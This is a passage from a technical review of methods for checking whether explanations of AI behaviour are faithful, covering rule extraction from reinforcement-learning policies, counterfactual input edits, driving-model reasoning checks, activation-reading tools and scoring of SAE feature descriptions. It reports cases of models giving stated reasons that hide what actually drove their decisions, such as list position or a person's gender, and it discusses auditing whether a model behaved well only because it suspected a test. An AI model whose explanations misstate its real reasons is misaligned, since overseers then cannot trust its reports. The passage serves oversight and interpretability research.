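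The researchers also had the rules choose the actions in each task. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, rules with an average fidelity of 74% earned only about 15% of the highest score recorded. Terra and colleagues attribute this to a few wrong actions in critical states. In the antenna task, rules with 70% fidelity earned a reward of 10.88, close to the policy's 11.08, while rules with 80% fidelity earned only 10.10. Fidelity therefore doesn't measure how much the mismatches affect reward. Reward also doesn't show whether the rules describe the policy, because an explanation that made a bad policy sound sensible could produce rules that earn more than the policy does.

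### Checking claims about order with temporal logic

Rules like these apply to one state at a time. Claims about the order of events need *temporal logic*, which combines true-or-false statements with operators such as "always" and "until". In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), the basic statements are tests that a program can evaluate at each step from the state and the action. For the rescue game, let r mean that the engineer is in a room with rubble, c that its action is to clear rubble, and e that it has explored every room. With G for "always", U for "until" and ¬ for "not", the two explanations of the step east become:

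- "Clears rubble as soon as it finds it": G(r → c)
- "Explores every room before clearing rubble": ¬c U e

A program can check both formulas on any trajectory. If the engineer walks away from rubble even once, the first explanation is false.

A recording that ends early needs special care. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) uses a version of the logic for finite recordings, in which the operators work differently at the end. For example, ¬c U e is false if the recording stops before the engineer has explored every room, even if it has left all the rubble alone. A detector should treat that case as undecided.

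Translating the explanation is a bigger source of error. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which presents a system for such translations, points out that natural language, unlike a formula, is ambiguous. The translator has to decide, for instance, whether "as soon as" allows the engineer to let the medic pass first. In some temporal logics, the formula could set a time limit of five steps, but the explanation may not justify any particular number.

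An earlier translator, *CoT-TL* (2024), averaged 87% accuracy. In one case it produced "always" where the correct operator was "eventually", probably because the instruction contained the word "always". Suppose a detector with this translation accuracy checks 1,000 explanations, 100 of them false. If every mistranslation of a true explanation caused a false alarm, the detector would raise 117 false alarms and at most 100 correct flags. Newer models probably translate better, but someone should still read the formula before acting on a flag.

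In a simulator, a program can read r and c directly from the state, but on a physical robot, a person or a vision model may have to judge whether the rubble is gone. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of roughly 150 works on verification in robot learning, notes that the physical world lacks the well-defined, easy-to-apply criteria available in mathematics and code. Errors in these judgments can make a true explanation look false or a false one look true.

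### Summaries of whole policies

Many of the policy summaries covered in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) are selected sequences of behavior for a person to watch. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model describe the whole policy in words. Their system, SySLLM, records 50 episodes of each agent in simple grid games, or five in Crafter, a longer game inspired by Minecraft. It converts every observation and action into text, and GPT-4 Turbo writes several summaries. SySLLM then selects one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual. This helps avoid odd summaries, but it doesn't check whether the selected summary is true, because all the summaries may share the same mistake.

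To evaluate SySLLM's summaries, the researchers had graduate students with experience in the field watch a two-minute video of each agent and write their own summaries. They then split all the summaries into single claims and compared them. SySLLM's summaries had an average precision of 0.839 (the share of SySLLM's claims that the students supported) and an average recall of 0.840 (the share of the students' claims that SySLLM also made), with half credit for partial matches.

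However, a summary can agree with experts without being true. The summary with the highest precision (0.929) describes a Crafter agent that chooses its actions uniformly at random. It calls the agent's behavior "predictable" and refers to its "consistent, ineffective patterns of action". This is fair if it means only that the agent reliably does badly, but a reader might think the agent's actions can be predicted. A program could easily test that by checking whether the actions depend on what the agent observes.

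The experts did reject a claim that another agent "frequently checks for walls". But a video shows only how an agent moves, so they had little evidence about what it checks.

In a separate study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred SySLLM's text summaries over highlight videos. Participants were no better at picking out the right agent from three short clips with the summaries than with the videos, although the summaries made them significantly more confident about one of the three agents. An overseer who asked users which explanations they trusted would learn little about which ones were accurate.

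### Rare states

A false explanation can easily go undetected if the agent contradicts it only in unusual situations. A behavior that occurs in 2% of episodes has a 36% chance of appearing in none of the 50 recordings (0.98^50). With five recordings, as in Crafter, even a behavior that occurs in 20% of episodes has a 33% chance of being missed (0.8^5). Longer episodes don't solve this if the behavior depends on something fixed at the start of each episode, such as the layout of the building.

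Average scores also hide rare errors. If an explanation is wrong in one state in 1,000, its fidelity is 99.9%, even if that is the state in which the robot pushes rubble onto a victim. Optimizing for fidelity can make the problem worse, because leaving out rare situations can raise the score. Terra and colleagues' system averaged 63.1% accuracy when it used every recorded situation, and 67.4% when it kept only the most frequent ones, which made up about 70% of each group. The shorter list may give an operator a better overview, but an overseer should test the discarded situations first.

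If a policy has few possible inputs, a detector can test all of them. *Procedure without Judgment* (Senthilkumar, 2026) does this for access-control policies, which decide who may use a resource. For each decision, a program finds every *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of facts that guarantees the decision but stops guaranteeing it if any fact is removed. If a robot always clears rubble in its room, "there is rubble here" is such a reason. "There is rubble here and the medic is nearby" isn't, because the medic's location makes no difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an exact minimal sufficient reason in 58% of 120 cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 50%, so fairly recent models still make mistakes that an exact check can catch.

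Zhang and colleagues' version of Pacman would also be small enough. The agent's input records whether each of four sides has a wall and whether it has a ghost, the direction of the nearest food, and whether the ghosts are frightened. With four possible directions for the food, that makes 2,048 combinations. The rescue game has more than a million combinations of explored and unexplored rooms alone.

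For larger policies, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes formal from probabilistic verification, and single-step from multi-step properties. A formal proof that the robot always clears rubble in its room would cover rare states that no sample contains. Proving that it explores every room first is harder, because the proof must also account for how the building changes as the robot acts.

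Where a proof isn't practical, the detector can search for states in which a wrong action would be costly, or in which the explanation's rules and the surrogate disagree. This should find more contradictions than random sampling with the same number of runs. But the share of failures among these states doesn't measure how often the explanation is wrong in normal use, so the detector should report it separately from the random sampling results.

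## Changing the input to check a model's stated reasons

Language models, and robot controllers built on them, can explain their own decisions. A stated reason implies a prediction about what the model would do if that reason no longer applied. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, citing the show's popularity in its written reasoning. But the show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs, about the rate expected from random choice.

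### The counterfactual test

The test has four steps:

1. Give the model an input and record its decision and explanation.
2. Change one factor in the input and leave the rest alone.
3. Run the model again. If the decision changes, the factor has influence.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the factor, and compare this with the factor's influence.

| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation doesn't mention it |
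|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | Match | Omission |
| Decision stays the same | Contradiction | Match |

In the example, the model's explanation omits list position. Its claim about popularity may contradict its actual logic, but the researchers would have to test that separately by putting an obscure show first and seeing whether the model picked it just as often.

A single changed decision may be due to chance, so Karvonen and colleagues ran each version of the input 30 times and compared how often the behavior occurred. Other researchers turn off the randomness in the model's output and run each version once. This takes much less computation, but a trivial edit can then change a decision that was nearly a tie.

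A detector needs all four cells of the table. If it checked only whether explanations mention influential factors, an explanation that mentioned everything would pass. Karvonen and colleagues found this problem when they gave models posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and added the user's opinion. Claude Opus 4.8, explaining the other models' verdicts as an outside observer, attributed every verdict to the user's opinion. It was right only when the opinion had changed the verdict, so it did no better than chance.

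### Training models to mention what influenced them

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) used the test as a training signal for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The researchers edited the questions by either inserting a random word, as in "Jordan *secretly* stayed late at the office", or adding someone's opinion, such as a teacher's, in favor of a wrong answer. They selected the examples so that half of the edits changed the model's answer.

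Let I be 1 if the edit changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let M be 1 if the explanation of the new answer mentions the edit. The reward for an explanation is

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward explanations more likely. The overall score is the correlation between I and M across all examples. A model that mentioned 80% of the influential edits and 20% of the others would score 0.6. A model that mentioned every edit, or none, would score zero.

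| Model and type of edit | Before training | After training | After training, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

Training worked well on new questions from the same datasets. Generalization to new datasets was strong in only one of the four cases, and the two scores for random words are close to zero, though Cheah and colleagues call the generalization consistent.

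Training on one type of edit did little to improve scores on the other. The only clear gain was Llama's score on random words, which rose from 0.048 to 0.178 after training on opinions. The paper's discussion reverses this, describing transfer from random words to opinions, and takes it as a hint that the model had learned an abstract rule about disclosing influences. The paper's table doesn't support that reading, since Llama scored only 0.057 on opinions after training on random words.

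The reward also has two weaknesses. The researchers measured influence only once, on the original model, and they acknowledge that training may change which edits matter. Their program also detects mentions by searching for the inserted word, which they warn may miss paraphrases. It can also reward an explanation that doesn't give the word as a reason. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and Llama has to say what Remy will do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" changed Llama's answer to making sure the directions were accurate. The trained model explained that Remy would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation received the full reward because it contains "tutorially", even though it argues against the answer.

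*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method for rewarding reasoning that helps a second model predict the answer to an altered input. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this method gained 35 percentage points in tests with a planted hint but only 2 points on more general questions.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to predict whether a specific edit would change their behavior. The models trained on ordinary conversations but also improved on planted hints, which weren't in their training data. They had more trouble volunteering the reason for an answer. After training on full explanations, a 397-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether to attribute its answer to the hint 68% of the time, up from 59%, and Qwen3-8B didn't improve.

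### Driving models that write out their reasons

A robot's decision is a movement, so a detector also has to check that the movement matches the robot's stated reasoning. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links in a driving model's reasoning, including whether the description fits the camera image and whether the planned path fits the stated maneuver. Its balanced accuracy was 87% overall, lowest on the links between the image, the scene description and the justification (78–81%) and highest on whether the chosen maneuver followed from the justification (94%). Its training labels came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87–95% of examples, depending on the link.

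Using the critic as a reward raised the share of fully consistent outputs to 61.4%, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to drive accurately. Gemini also judged these results, so any mistakes it made could affect both the training and the evaluation.

A model can pass all five checks without using its reasoning to steer, so the researchers also changed the input. They used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 driving scenes. Shown a cyclist, one model wrote that it should slow down, then planned to speed up. Another wrote that it would yield but steered without braking.

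The model trained with Pinocchio both changed its path appropriately and gave the hazard as the reason in 7.6% of the 66 scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three. Their model's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes (31.8%). In 16 of those, its reasoning either missed the hazard or didn't connect it to the maneuver, so a passenger who read only the reasoning would not have learned why the car changed course.

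### Policies that can choose to do nothing

Some policies often have to do nothing, which leaves an overseer little to examine except the stated reason. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides when to speak. The assistant should stay silent about 87% of the time. They used Qwen3-8B, which can either write out its reasoning before deciding or decide directly.

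Turning on reasoning changed the model's policy. The model spoke at 23.2% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, down from 98.9%, but missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. An overseer who turns on reasoning to find out why a policy acts as it does may therefore get an explanation of a different policy.

Mendi and Bent tested whether the model's decisions depended on the content of its reasoning by editing the reasoning instead of the conversation. They compared its decisions with the complete reasoning, with the reasoning cut off halfway, and with neutral filler of the same length in its place. Cutting the reasoning off changed 27.7% of decisions, and filler changed 40.3%. Much of the effect came from disrupting the format, which pushed the model back toward speaking almost every time, so the 27.7% figure alone is not good evidence that the second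 half mattered a great deal. The difference of 12.6 points is a better measure of how much the content of the first half mattered, and it was modest but statistically significant.

Mendi and Bent also tried to strengthen this dependence by adding a bonus to the training reward when finishing the reasoning led to a different decision from cutting it short. This didn't help. Over three training runs with the bonus, the difference was between 6.3 and 11.0 points, never above that of the untrained model. Without the bonus, it ranged from −7.0 to 11.0 points, so comparing a single run of each could have suggested that the bonus helped, hurt or made no difference. A model could also earn the bonus by depending on the format of its reasoning, which is the flaw that the filler test exposed.

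The researchers then compared the model's stated reasons with those represented in its activations. GPT-5 sorted each stated reason for speaking into one of five types, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept, and a probe predicted the type from the activations. The most useful cases were the 89 in which the untrained model's stated reason differed from the correct one. At the end of the reasoning, the probe matched the stated reason in 40.4% of these cases and the correct one in 20.2%. Before the reasoning began, it matched the stated reason in 25.8% and the correct one in 34.8%, but this difference could be due to chance.

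This may not show that the stated reason was the real one, because by the end the model has already written the reason down, and the probe may only be detecting that text. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model forms its stated reason while it writes. One of their trained policies doesn't fit this account well, because the probe matched its stated reason in 51.2% of cases both before and after the reasoning. The categories are also unreliable, since two people who sorted 120 reasoning samples chose the same type only 38.3% of the time.

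### Whether self-explanations help predict behavior

An explanation that fails some of these tests may still be useful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do. Researchers can measure this by having a person or another model predict how the model will answer a changed question, first without the explanation and then with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) both use this design.

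The largest positive result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgments about cases such as whether a patient has heart disease, and five other models predict the answers for similar cases. They measured the gain as

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is about 33%, because it corrects a third of the errors. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average.

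However, for 5–15% of explanations, all five predictors made a wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The stated principle implied that it would drive straight on again, but its choice depended on gender.

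Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. They take the difference as evidence that a model's explanations contain information about itself that other models can't provide. But the drop is small, so most of the benefit comes from information that any capable model could supply.

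Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from the self-explanations of either model they tested. After training to explain themselves, the models wrote confident, specific explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The two studies used very different cases. Mayne and colleagues' models judged short profiles with a few features, which an explanation can easily cover. Karvonen and colleagues looked for behavior that was surprising given the prompt, which is the behavior an overseer would most want explained and where a conventional explanation is more likely to be wrong.

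### Whether reading activations helps

If a model's stated reasons are unreliable, an overseer might look for the real ones in its activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for this: activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), natural language autoencoders, and labeled SAE features. A predictor model read a conversation with Gemma 3 27B and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change a given behavior. The researchers knew the correct answers because they had tested the edits on Gemma. The table shows the predictor's AUC over 1,294 edits.

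| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools worked better than reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. Changing the number of tool calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts overnight.

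The tools often identified both the factor and the behavior but almost never connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behavior, the autoencoder's text stated the causal link for only three. In one misleading case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals and filled in the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's text was about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a famous name and that changing the default wouldn't matter, but changing it eliminated the behavior.

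Similar tools have helped auditors find behavior that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behavior often shows up in the activations as a concept missing from the prompt, whereas natural behavior is usually caused by something in the prompt. Their study didn't let the predictor alter the activations, because that would come close to running the edit. The result therefore applies to reading activations, not to experiments that alter them, such as the Texas and California swap.

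### Unnatural edits, combined causes and untested factors

A model may react to the strangeness of an edit instead of its meaning. "Tutorially" is an odd word in a question about directions, and no sensible explanation would give it as a reason. Cheah and colleagues reduced this problem by having a model rank several edits and keeping the most natural one. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changes whole concepts instead of single words. But when Mayne and colleagues applied that method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent records. They instead paired real records that differed in at most two features. This keeps the cases realistic, but if two features differ, the test can't show which one changed the decision.

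Testing factors one at a time can also miss interactions between them. Gemma misstated the output range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 when Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Renaming only "max" reduced the error rate to about 17%, and renaming only "min" to about 7%. The error therefore depended mostly on having both names. An explanation that cited only "max" would pass the test for that factor but omit the role of "min".

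The test can wrongly report a contradiction when two causes are present and either alone would produce the action. Suppose a robot clears rubble if there is a victim behind it or if it blocks the stairs, and both are true. The robot says it is clearing the rubble because of the victim. If the detector removes the victim from the input, the robot still clears the rubble, so its true explanation appears false. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses this problem for experiments on a model's internals, and argues that researchers can run a model on the same input as often as they like, testing a different cause each time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a small circuit with two sufficient pathways to show that intervening on each component separately can distinguish explanations that otherwise fit equally well.

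The detector should remove both causes, then restore each one alone. If the robot leaves the rubble alone when both are absent and clears it when either is present, its explanation was true but incomplete. A detector should run this test for any plausible alternative cause before reporting a contradiction. It can't test every combination, because even ten factors that are each present or absent produce 1,024 combinations.

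A model may leave a factor out of its explanation only because the explanation is short. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this by sampling a model's reasoning many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, taking 16 samples instead of one made it much more likely that at least one would mention the hint, and for one small model the rate came close to 90%. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. An overseer should worry more about a factor that is missing from every sample than about one that appears in some.

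A model can pass these tests and still be influenced by a factor that nobody thought to change. Karvonen and colleagues address this with CHIVE, a system in which an AI agent looks for surprising behavior, proposes possible causes and tests them with 10 to 15 edits to the input. Each investigation costs about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the model under study. The agent can find causes that the model never mentions, such as an item's position in a list, but it can still miss some.

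Other causes cannot be isolated by editing the input. An auditor may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test, but removing every sign of a test could change much else in the prompt. Overseers would most need activation tools in cases like this, and Karvonen and colleagues regard the tools' failure on causes that can be checked as a bad sign for these harder ones.

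## Predicting when a neuron or feature activates from its description

A description of a neuron or SAE feature, such as "mentions of dogs", implies which texts should activate it. A detector can test this by running the model on some texts and recording how strongly the neuron or feature responds. Because the response is a number, the description is easier to score than a model's stated reason for a decision. The hard parts are choosing the texts and deciding what to conclude from a good score.

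### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern for most later work. They had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then checked the descriptions. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect passages that strongly activate a neuron, and have GPT-4 describe what they have in common.
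2. Give GPT-4 the description and some passages without the activations, and have it predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token.
3. Compare the predictions with the neuron's real activations.

The *simulation score* is the Pearson correlation between the two:

ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions and activations have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The largest values have the most influence on the score. For example, if the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the score is 0.97, even though the predictions missed the activation on the last token.

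Simulation starts from what the artifact does, like METAMON, which runs a method and then asks a model whether the result fits the documentation. Simulation therefore gives little evidence about texts that fit the description but that nobody has run through the artifact.

Most of the descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the number at about 1,700 and audited a random 300 of them. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each description, and they searched a large body of text for other passages that activated the neuron. The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. One neuron, described as activating on "color-related words", responded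 to a sentence with "violet" and "pink" but not to one with "magenta", and it also responded to a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

The audit was strict because it counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had based its descriptions on the strongest activations. But it also exposed a weakness in the simulation score, which Bills and colleagues calculated from ten passages per description, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If "2001" occurs in one passage in 1,000, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

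### Detection and fuzzing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions. An SAE feature is inactive on almost every token, so the main thing to predict is whether it activates at all.

In *detection*, a language model, the scorer, reads the description and five short texts, and is prompted to "determine which examples possess the feature". In *fuzzing*, some words in each text are between marks, and the scorer has to decide whether every marked token "is correctly labeled". For the description "mentions of dogs", the scorer in detection might judge the sentence "The vet examined the beagle". In fuzzing, it would see the same sentence with either "beagle" or "vet" marked, and only marking "beagle" would be correct.

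Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost an estimated $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Fuzzing also agreed with human judgment better than simulation did, and detection agreed about as well. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fit the texts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

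Running both fuzzing and detection is useful because a large difference between their scores shows what is wrong with a description. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline described one feature as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", and the feature did respond to words such as "is" in "This is needed because". The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, since the scorer could recognize the right verbs once they were marked, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear in most texts and the description gives too little information about the context.

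### Contradictions and omissions in a worked example

Suppose a detector runs the model on 100 texts, and 20 of them activate the feature described as "mentions of dogs". A scorer that sees only the description predicts that 15 of the texts will activate the feature, and 12 of those 15 do.

| | Feature activates | Feature doesn't activate |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer predicts activation | 12 | 3 |
| Scorer predicts no activation | 8 | 77 |

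- Precision is 12/15 = 0.80.
- Recall is 12/20 = 0.60.
- Balanced accuracy is (12/20 + 77/80)/2 ≈ 0.78.

The three false predictions contradict the description, because these texts mention dogs and the feature didn't activate. The eight missed activations show that the description is incomplete. If those eight texts are about wolves and foxes, "mentions of canines" would be a better description. If they are about hot weather, the feature has a second trigger unrelated to dogs, which an overseer would want to know about.

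Any of these 11 errors could also come from the scorer, which might not recognize a Weimaraner as a dog. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower scores. A person or a stronger model should check the failed texts before anyone rewrites the description.

Activating texts are also far more common in the example than in practice, since most features respond to a tiny share of text. If the feature responded to one text in 1,000 and the scorer had the same error rates, balanced accuracy would still be 0.78, but precision would fall to 1.6%. An overseer relying on the description would then be wrong about roughly 98% of the texts where they expected the feature to be active.

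### Choosing the texts

Paulo and colleagues scored each description on 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. They took ten of the activating texts from each tenth of the activation range. The median score was 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random.

How well a description scores also depends on the texts used to write it. For one feature, a model given only the texts with the strongest activations described "the concept of a buffer", meaning something that separates or protects, which got a detection score of 0.74. A model given texts from the whole range of activations found that the feature also responded to "buff" and to the television character Buffy, and its description scored 0.93. But for a feature about food and leftovers, using the whole range produced a vague description of prepositions and articles that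 scored 0.54, while the description based on the strongest activations scored 0.89. A sensible approach is to write both descriptions and keep the one that scores better on new texts.

Choosing the non-activating texts at random makes the test too easy. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but random texts rarely contain "stop", so they rarely reveal the error. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, but the test reveals this only if the activating texts include "stop" after "won't". A good set of texts would include cases where a plausible but wrong description gives the wrong prediction, such as "The bus will stop here" for the first description.

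Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, raise a similar problem with activating texts. Suppose a feature responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles, both rarely mentioned. A random sample of test texts probably mentions neither, in which case a description that covers only Socrates will get a perfect score by predicting no activation every time. Paulo and colleagues avoid this by making sure half of their texts activate the feature.

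Yes-or-no questions also don't measure how strongly the feature responds. Zhang and Wang's method, DAME, gives the scorer three texts, one each with low, medium and high activation, and asks it to rank them by activation using only the description. They tested it on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and one that swapped the triggers for medium and high activation. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. A method that predicts strength on a fixed scale did so for 67, and the yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22. Zhang and Wang designed this test around an error that yes-or-no questions can't detect, so it doesn't show that DAME is better at catching ordinary mistakes.

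Zhang and Wang also found that the features contributing most to an SAE's total activation had slightly worse descriptions. The scorer ranked all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but an average over all features does not show it, and an overseer will encounter the top quarter most often.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because researchers have so many choices to make. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that pipeline choices account for most of the variance in scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) concerns shortcuts in the test data that let a scorer do well without using the description.

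### Writing texts to fit the description

A detector can also have a language model write texts that fit the description, then check whether the component responds to them. This is the closest equivalent to Kang and colleagues' document testing, in which a model wrote tests from a comment without seeing the code. Testing with generated texts is good at finding contradictions because it tries cases that the description covers but that may be rare in ordinary text. It can't find a second trigger that the description doesn't mention.

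*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests descriptions in a simple way. Given a description, a model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the first five have the higher average activation. This test is easy to pass. If a feature responds strongly to one sentence about dogs but doesn't respond to the other four, "mentions of dogs" can still pass.

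If the texts fail to activate the feature, the description may be wrong or the feature itself may be unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these two causes by leaving the description out. They give 15 short texts that activate a feature to GPT-4.1 mini, which writes ten more like them. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of new texts that activate it. This is roughly the precision that a perfect description would have.

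The researchers measured 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million. Of these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of how well a description predicts activations, but 82 of the 1,347 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The sensitivity scores use only ten texts per feature, so some of the 82 could be due to chance. A feature that really responds to 80% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 23 features that scored 0.2 or less.

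The new texts were good imitations. In a blind comparison, people called 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 that failed seemed unrelated.

Suppose a feature has the label "harmful requests", and every text that activates it is a harmful request. If its sensitivity is 0.5, the feature fails to activate on half of similar requests, even though the label looks right. An overseer who used it as an alarm would miss those requests, and rewording the label would help only if someone could work out what they had in common. One known cause of low sensitivity is *absorption*, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, stops activating on algebra because a more specific feature activates instead.

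Sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with a million. The true figures may be lower, because Tian and colleagues left out features that were rare or that stopped responding when the text was shortened. In the largest SAEs, this excluded 79% of features.

### What a component responds to and what it does

These checks all concern which texts activate a component. A unit test can check a function's documentation directly, because the documentation usually describes what the function returns. But a neuron's output is only a number that thousands of other units use, so testing a claim about the neuron's role means changing that number, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Texas feature.

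Huang and colleagues tested neuron descriptions by swapping activations. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, copying its activation from the first sentence into the second should make the model answer 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places. For each concept, they swapped a growing share of the neurons, starting with those whose descriptions had the highest simulation scores. On most tasks, this changed the model's answers no more than swapping random neurons. It had a larger effect for numbers, but still much less than swapping the neurons whose activations best matched the concept.

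This shows that a high simulation score poorly predicts which neurons control an answer, but the descriptions may still be right about what the neurons respond to. The model seems to spread each concept over hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. Even an accurate description of one neuron's small contribution would therefore fail this test.

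Gur-Arieh and colleagues give each SAE feature description separate input and output scores. The input score is the ten-sentence test described above. For the output score, they force the feature to stay strongly active while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". They repeat this with two other features chosen at random, then give a second model the description and all three sets of text. The description passes if the second model picks the set produced with the described feature, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

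One of their features responds to sentences about competition in business and makes the model more likely to write about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The table shows how well three descriptions of this feature would probably perform.

| Description | Input check | Output check |
|---|---|---|
| "Competition in business" | Pass | Fail |
| "War" | Fail | Pass |
| "War as a metaphor for business competition" | Pass | Pass |

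The first two descriptions are both half right. An auditor who read only "war" might worry about a model discussing airline prices, and one who read only "competition in business" wouldn't expect the feature to change what the model writes about.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried writing descriptions based on the words that a feature makes more likely. For one set of features in Gemma 2 2B, these descriptions passed the output check 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for descriptions based on activating texts. The descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input check, and combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results overall. A detector should therefore check whether a description is about the feature's inputs or its outputs before flagging it for failing one check.

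Some features are much easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was 0.60. In their experiments, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly better scores for descriptions of their effects, so discarding every feature with a low fuzzing score would lose some that an overseer could understand.

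Output descriptions can also help find triggers that a dataset has missed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never activated on a large dataset and built prompts from the words each one promotes or suppresses. This activated 576 of them, mostly with one-word prompts. Such prompts are hardly natural text, but they show that a feature with no recorded activations may still respond to some input.

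### Explainers that test their own descriptions

In the standard pipeline, a model writes one description and gets no feedback on its score. Newer explainers use the test results to improve the description.

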